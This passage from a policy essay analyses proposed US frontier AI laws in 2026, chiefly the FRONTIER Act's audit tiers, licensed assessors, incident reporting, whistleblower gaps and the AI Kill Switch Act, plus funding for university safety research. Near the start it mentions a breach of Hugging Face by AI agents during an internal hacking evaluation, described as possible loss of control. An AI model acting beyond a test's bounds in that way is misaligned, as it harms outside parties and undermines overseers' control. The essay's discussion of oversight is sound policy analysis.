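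The Hugging Face attack is a useful case for checking these rules because it began during an internal evaluation. The FRONTIER Act makes no exception for loss of control during tests, so OpenAI would probably have had to report the attack. But the bill doesn't define loss of control, so a company could argue that agents in a hacking test were only doing what the test encouraged.

Representative Ted Lieu's AI Kill Switch Act has a larger gap. It would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to slow or shut down a powerful AI system, but according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), it covers only systems offered to third parties and only incidents outside structured testing. Lieu introduced the bill two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach. The bill might not have applied to that breach, which began inside a test and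 involved an unreleased model.

Liability gives companies a reason to prevent harms that no regulator has thought of, because they may have to pay for the damage. It works poorly for the worst cases, since a catastrophe could cost more than a company owns. It could also discourage companies from documenting dangers, unless disclosure rules required them to look for any. The FRONTIER Act would leave generally applicable laws in place, so suits like California's against OpenAI could probably continue.

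### Protecting employees who speak up

In a company-centred system, employees are often the only people who know that a test was too narrow or that a manager ignored a warning. The House bill's sponsors seemed to recognise this in June, when they released a broader discussion draft, the Great American AI Act. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* lists whistleblower protections among the draft's main provisions on advanced models.

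The sponsors then split the draft into several bills. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) of the FRONTIER Act from Rep. Lori Trahan's office lists no whistleblower protection. That bill would let any member of the public, presumably including employees, report a critical safety incident to the government in confidence. But confidentiality doesn't help much if only three people knew about the incident and the company can guess who reported it.

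Broadband Breakfast reports that H.R. 8516, a package of AI bills introduced in April, includes support for AI whistleblowers. In Utah, state representative Doug Fiefia plans to reintroduce a bill that would protect employees who disclose problems.

Two of the three researchers OpenAI dismissed said the company had objected to how they dealt with outside safety organisations. A law that protected only reports to the government wouldn't have covered those conversations, whoever is right about what was said in them. A better law would also protect employees who gave relevant information to a licensed assessor, as long as the assessor had to keep trade secrets confidential.

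### Audits under the FRONTIER Act

The FRONTIER Act is also the main American proposal for an evaluator-centred system. It has three tiers, and companies in each tier must also meet the requirements of the tiers below.

| Tier | Who is in it | What the tier adds |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Any company that has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ calculations | Reports on new models and on critical safety incidents |
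| Large frontier developer | Those with revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over the past three years | A published safety framework, an annual audit and registration with the government |
| Very large frontier developer | Those with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over the past three years | Continuing assessment by a licensed independent verification organisation |

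The online commentary *Congress moves at tech pace* puts roughly five companies in the top tier.

The continuing assessment would cover more than the annual audit. Suppose a company's safety framework promises that staff will test whether every new model can help with biological weapons. An annual auditor would check whether staff ran the tests. The licensed organisation doing the continuing assessment would also judge whether the tests were good enough. A company with a weak framework could pass the audit by following it, although the government would set minimum requirements for frameworks.

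Both kinds of assessor could see unredacted documents and question staff. The company could make annual auditors work on its premises and forbid them to copy documents or take notes. It would publish a redacted version of the audit report and explain the redactions.

The licensed organisation would report at least every six months and send each report to the company and the government at the same time. The company would then have 14 days to tell the assessor how it planned to respond, and the assessor would have another seven days to say in writing whether the plan was adequate. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the company would send the government the main findings and the assessor's opinion of its plan, and publish a redacted copy of the report.

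This procedure would make it hard for a company to hide a bad finding, but wouldn't by itself force the company to fix the problem. The Commerce Department could write rules requiring corrective action in some circumstances. If it found an imminent catastrophic risk, it could also suspend a model's development or use, at first for up to 45 days and then in renewable periods of up to 90 days. Fathom (2026), the non-profit that campaigns for licensed verifiers, supports the bill but wants the government to be able to push companies to close gaps before a catastrophe is imminent. That seems right, because an order issued once the danger is imminent may come too late to prevent it.

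### What licensed assessors would judge, and for whom

Under the FRONTIER Act, the assessors would have to judge a company's precautions adequate if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. This standard is awkward because evaluators know how to look for dangers, but few have any special skill in predicting how much good a model will do, and its developer has a strong incentive to give a high estimate. A company that expected its model to cure diseases could argue for weaker safeguards.

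The standard also covers only catastrophes. The bill would not require an assessor to report finding that a chatbot was making teenagers emotionally dependent, although it would preserve state laws that protect minors.

The company would hire its own annual auditor. Neither could have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's fee couldn't depend on the result. But those rules wouldn't stop a company from switching to a friendlier auditor the next year. The very large companies would also choose their own licensed assessors, subject to conflict-of-interest rules that the Commerce Department would write.

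Licensing is meant to counter that weakness. If a model that an assessor had approved turned out to lack adequate protection against catastrophic risk, the government would have to revoke the assessor's licence. The assessor could keep it by showing that it had found the problem and recommended an adequate fix that the company hadn't made. This gives an assessor a strong reason to report what it finds. But catastrophes are rare, so a lenient assessor could keep its licence for many years without anyone learning that its work was poor. The government could order a second assessment to check, if it had staff who could judge the results.

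The bill would also protect licensed assessors from most lawsuits over catastrophes. An injured person, or the family of someone who died, would have to prove wilful misconduct with clear and convincing evidence. Small non-profits might refuse the work without some protection, since even METR couldn't survive a billion-dollar judgment. But with this much protection, the threat of losing a licence would have to be the main thing keeping assessors careful.

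The licensing system therefore depends on the office that runs it. The June draft would have given the job to CAISI's director, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). The FRONTIER Act gives it to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, who would have 180 days to write rules on frameworks, licensing and model changes. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* criticizes the bill for creating this post in a single line of its definitions. The bill's fee on large companies would cover only the cost of registering them. Congress would need to give the office its own budget and enough technical staff, or licensing could become a formality.

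### Government review instead of private assessors

Representative Josh Gottheimer wants a government agency to review the most advanced models before release. He thinks third-party audits alone aren't enough, according to the opinion newsletter Amuse on X.

The Foundation for American Innovation's *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress's Best* argues for private assessors on the grounds that specialists in the AI industry have more expertise and capacity, and would compete with one another. Under its proposal, the Commerce Department would set the licensing standards and intervene only when a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk.

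The private approach is more practical for now. Stein and colleagues estimate that government review could take hundreds of auditors. The Institute for Progress puts the cost of each at $350,000 a year, so 200 of them would cost $70 million a year, seven times CAISI's appropriation for 2026. The United States could easily afford this, but hiring the auditors would take years, and a mandatory review would delay every advanced model in the meantime.

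Gottheimer has a point about private testers' lack of security clearances, though. The government could review models for the few dangers that involve classified information and leave the rest to licensed assessors. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that President Trump signed an executive order around the start of June setting up voluntary federal reviews of new frontier models. Congress could make these reviews compulsory for a short list of threats.

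### Who would be assessed, and at whose cost

Other proposals and agreements divide the work and its cost differently.

| Rule | Who is assessed | Who assesses | Who pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, annual audit | Large frontier developers | A qualified auditor chosen by the company | The company, with no payment tied to the result |
| FRONTIER Act, continuing assessment | Very large frontier developers | A licensed organisation chosen by the company | The company hires the assessor |
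| Gottheimer's approach | Developers of the most advanced models | The federal government | Presumably taxpayers |
| Bill in New York | Large frontier developers | An outside verifier, which the state must have accredited from 2029 | The company hires the verifier |
| EU code of practice | Companies that sign the code | Independent evaluators, if the company can find qualified ones | The company has to arrange it |
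| White House accord | Companies that volunteer | For OpenAI's November assessments, organisations OpenAI chose | Varies: Transluce takes no fee, but OpenAI pays for its computing |

The bill in the New York State Legislature would have outside verifiers check each year whether companies follow their own safety frameworks. It would delay the accreditation requirement to give new verifiers time to gain experience, though some early reports would then come from unaccredited verifiers. The exception in the EU's code is more worrying because a company could stop looking for an evaluator too soon. A government could prevent this by keeping a list of available evaluators and requiring the company to approach them.

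None of the American bills in the table would create the kind of pooled fund that Koivula and Tlaie proposed. But Keith (2026), in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, reports that Utah's lawmakers are considering how to prevent conflicts of interest when companies choose and pay their own auditors. The lawmakers could have the licensing office choose the auditor and bill the company. That would need only a small staff, whereas government review would need a large one.

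### The FRONTIER Act in December 2026

The FRONTIER Act is not law, and its sponsors may no longer agree on what it should contain. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it on 23 July, and it went to the Energy and Commerce Committee and the Science Committee (LegiScan, *US HB9925*, 2026). Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November and thought the package's bills might reach a floor vote in December (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026).

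The midterm elections then gave Democrats majorities in both chambers from January. Lau and colleagues cite a Politico report that Trahan is rewriting the bill and may go ahead without Obernolte, who hasn't agreed to the changes. The new version would expand incident reporting and add audits of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build new models with little human involvement.

The largest change concerns state law. The original bill would stop states from imposing new requirements on AI developers for catastrophic-risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. Its targets include frontier safety laws in California, New York and Illinois (SB 315). On 19 November, Trahan published an outline that would let states keep stricter rules, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). She had not released the full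 text by the end of the month.

Letting states go further makes sense while nobody knows which kind of audit works best. New York could try accrediting verifiers while another state assigned them, and Congress could copy whichever did better. Matt Schruers, who heads a technology trade group, told Keith's panel that inconsistent state rules would be especially costly for small businesses. That concern is reasonable for rules on ordinary AI products, but weaker for rules that apply only to companies spending billions of dollars on AI.

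Congress may not pass an AI law soon. Fiefia and a privacy advocate on the same panel both doubted that it would pass a comprehensive one within a year. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) describes support from both parties for frontier safety rules, but says divided government makes the scope and timing of any law uncertain.

Congress couldn't pass both the FRONTIER Act and Lieu's bill unchanged without creating a conflict. The FRONTIER Act as introduced would make Commerce's emergency orders the only way for the federal government to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk, but Lieu's bill would give a similar power to Homeland Security.

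### Whether there are enough assessors

A mandate does little good if there aren't enough competent assessors to carry it out. Apollo Research's assessment of four claims at OpenAI, for example, will take about two person-years. If licensed assessors had to check 40 claims at each of five companies every year, and each claim took as much work as those at OpenAI, about 100 assessors would be needed.

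That is possible, but it would take up a large part of a sector that Brundage and colleagues estimate at a few hundred people. Government employees couldn't simply join private assessors, and many of the others would have to give up research to do audits.

The FRONTIER Act makes some allowance for a shortage of assessors. Very large developers wouldn't need a licensed assessor until a year after the government had licensed one with room for a client. But one assessor with room for a single client would start that one-year period for all of them. Congress could improve the rule by starting the period only when licensed assessors had enough capacity for every company that needed one. It would also need to set a final deadline, since companies would otherwise benefit from keeping the assessment sector small.

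Small evaluators could still contribute, because a licensed organisation could subcontract specialised parts of an assessment to them. SecureBio, for example, could test a model on biology without having to judge a company's entire safety programme.

The bill would also require the Government Accountability Office, which investigates federal programmes for Congress, to report every year on the supply of licensed assessors. The office would count them, look for barriers to new ones and judge how independent they are of the AI industry. Its first report would be due a year after the bill became law. Amuse on X calls the review "useful and late", because companies may depend on a few assessors before anyone studies the problem. It suggests publishing waiting times and letting companies take valid evidence from one assessor to another.

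The review covers licensed organisations but not the auditors who would do the annual compliance checks. Those audits would begin within about a year of the bill becoming law, whether or not enough auditors existed. Public funding to train auditors and agreement on what they will check should both come well before then. Schruers wants legislators to define what an audit would measure, and suggests drawing on bodies such as the International Organization for Standardization. Assessors can agree on standards for access logs and security much sooner than on standards for whether a model is safe, so the first audits should concentrate on company practices.

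### Whether audits would protect the largest companies

Amuse on X also argues that audits favour established companies. A firm with $5 billion in revenue can keep a scarce assessor on retainer and absorb delays, while a small rival may run out of money waiting. OpenAI's support for parts of the FRONTIER Act adds to that suspicion. The company's backing in September was its first endorsement of a federal requirement for outside assessment, according to CBS News.

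OpenAI might want barriers for its rivals, but it might equally want more trust from customers or protection from a careless competitor. The bill's effects matter more than OpenAI's motives. Representative Scott Franklin, a co-sponsor, says the bill applies only to the "handful of companies" building the most powerful models (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026).

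The thresholds mostly support him. A company just inside the top tier spends about $3.3 billion a year on AI. Assessments at $10 million a year, the low end of what Koivula and Tlaie would charge each leading company, would add about 0.3% to that. A company just inside the middle tier spends about $330 million a year, so the same bill would add 3%. That is noticeable, but an annual compliance audit should cost less than continuing assessment.

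Delay is a more serious danger than fees. If five large companies hire every good assessor in advance, a sixth could be unable to comply. The standards could also be a problem if officials model them on existing companies' habits. A licensing office can reduce both risks by reserving some assessors' time for new entrants and accepting different testing methods.

The thresholds could also exclude dangerous models, because the government could raise them but not lower them. If researchers learn to train such models with fewer calculations, some could fall below the thresholds and be exempt from every requirement in the bill.

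### If universities do more

A government that wants universities to do more safety research has to fund it over many years. Britain is funding some of this research through the Alignment Project, which the Canadian and Australian governments' AI institutes also support, and through the Advanced Research and Invention Agency's programme on mathematical safety guarantees.

British researchers will also get computing power from industry. The News International's *Nvidia pledges $250 million in compute resources to boost UK AI safety* reports that the chipmaker will provide $50 million of computing a year for five years through British cloud companies. Recipients include Imperial College London, the Oxford-led BOLD lab and the SOFAIR project led by University College London. They will use it for research on the safety of AI agents, the security of foundation models and robotics.

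The pledge is worth about £37 million a year, more than the Alignment Project's fund of £27 million. If an hour on one chip costs $3, the pledge would keep about 1,900 chips running all year. That is far more than the four a typical academic can use, but a small fraction of the 100,000 or more on which companies trained a frontier model in 2025. The researchers could run many more experiments on open-weight models, but they couldn't reproduce what the leading companies do.

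Nvidia makes its money from AI chips, so it gains if agents become safe enough for more businesses to use. It has less reason to support research that might lead governments to slow AI down. Public grants for salaries would pay for British researchers to use Nvidia's computing power and give them more freedom in how they use it. A government should also plan for what happens after five years, since some doctorates take longer than that.

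American universities face a harder few years. Kovac (2026), in *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research*, reports that Michael Kratsios, the White House's science adviser, said overall federal research funding will fall in 2027. The pledged $5 billion will come from the National Science Foundation, NASA and other agencies, but it is for using AI in science, not making AI safer. Members of Congress also asked Kratsios about nearly $1 billion in held-up National Science Foundation grants.

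A proposed rule could do more lasting damage, because it would give political appointees, instead of scientific reviewers, the power to choose which research proposals receive federal money. Professors could then have reason to avoid work that might embarrass a company close to the White House. Kratsios defends the change as a way to fund more original ideas, and says awards will still depend on merit. But the rule would weaken a large part of the case for universities, which is that professors can follow evidence that people in power dislike.

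Governments can also help researchers at very little cost by protecting good-faith testers from lawsuits and requiring companies to let approved researchers study records of how people use chatbots, with users' names removed. These records would be particularly valuable for research on emotional dependence. The FRONTIER Act would give auditors and licensed assessors, but not academics, access to companies.

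### Measures that make sense under any mix

Whistleblower protection is useful whoever does most of the safety work. In a company-centred system, employees may be the only people who can reveal a problem. In an evaluator-centred system, employees can tell assessors which records to ask for. Academics can learn from what employees disclose publicly. Protection also costs the government little and doesn't depend on a supply of trained auditors.

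Incident reporting is similarly useful, provided it covers internal use and accidents during tests. It would show companies what had gone wrong elsewhere, help evaluators decide what to test, and give universities real failures to study. For that, the government would have to publish more than the FRONTIER Act requires. The bill calls only for an annual report to Congress and the president with anonymised totals, starting in 2028. Detailed accounts, with trade secrets and dangerous instructions removed, would be much more useful for preventing accidents.

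Good-faith testers also deserve legal protection under any mix, because even a company that does excellent work will miss some flaws.

Under each system, the government also needs enough technical staff to understand companies' incident reports, judge whether private assessors are competent, and choose which academic proposals to fund. Britain is expanding its institute, and the United States needs to rebuild its own whether or not Congress passes an audit law.

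The value of mandatory audits is less certain, because it depends on how many good assessors there are and how well the government supervises them. The value of large computing grants for universities depends on whether they have people to use them and how well findings from open-weight models apply to commercial ones. Governments could start both programs small and expand them as the evidence improves. They have less reason to delay whistleblower protection, which employees may need before licensed auditors are available.
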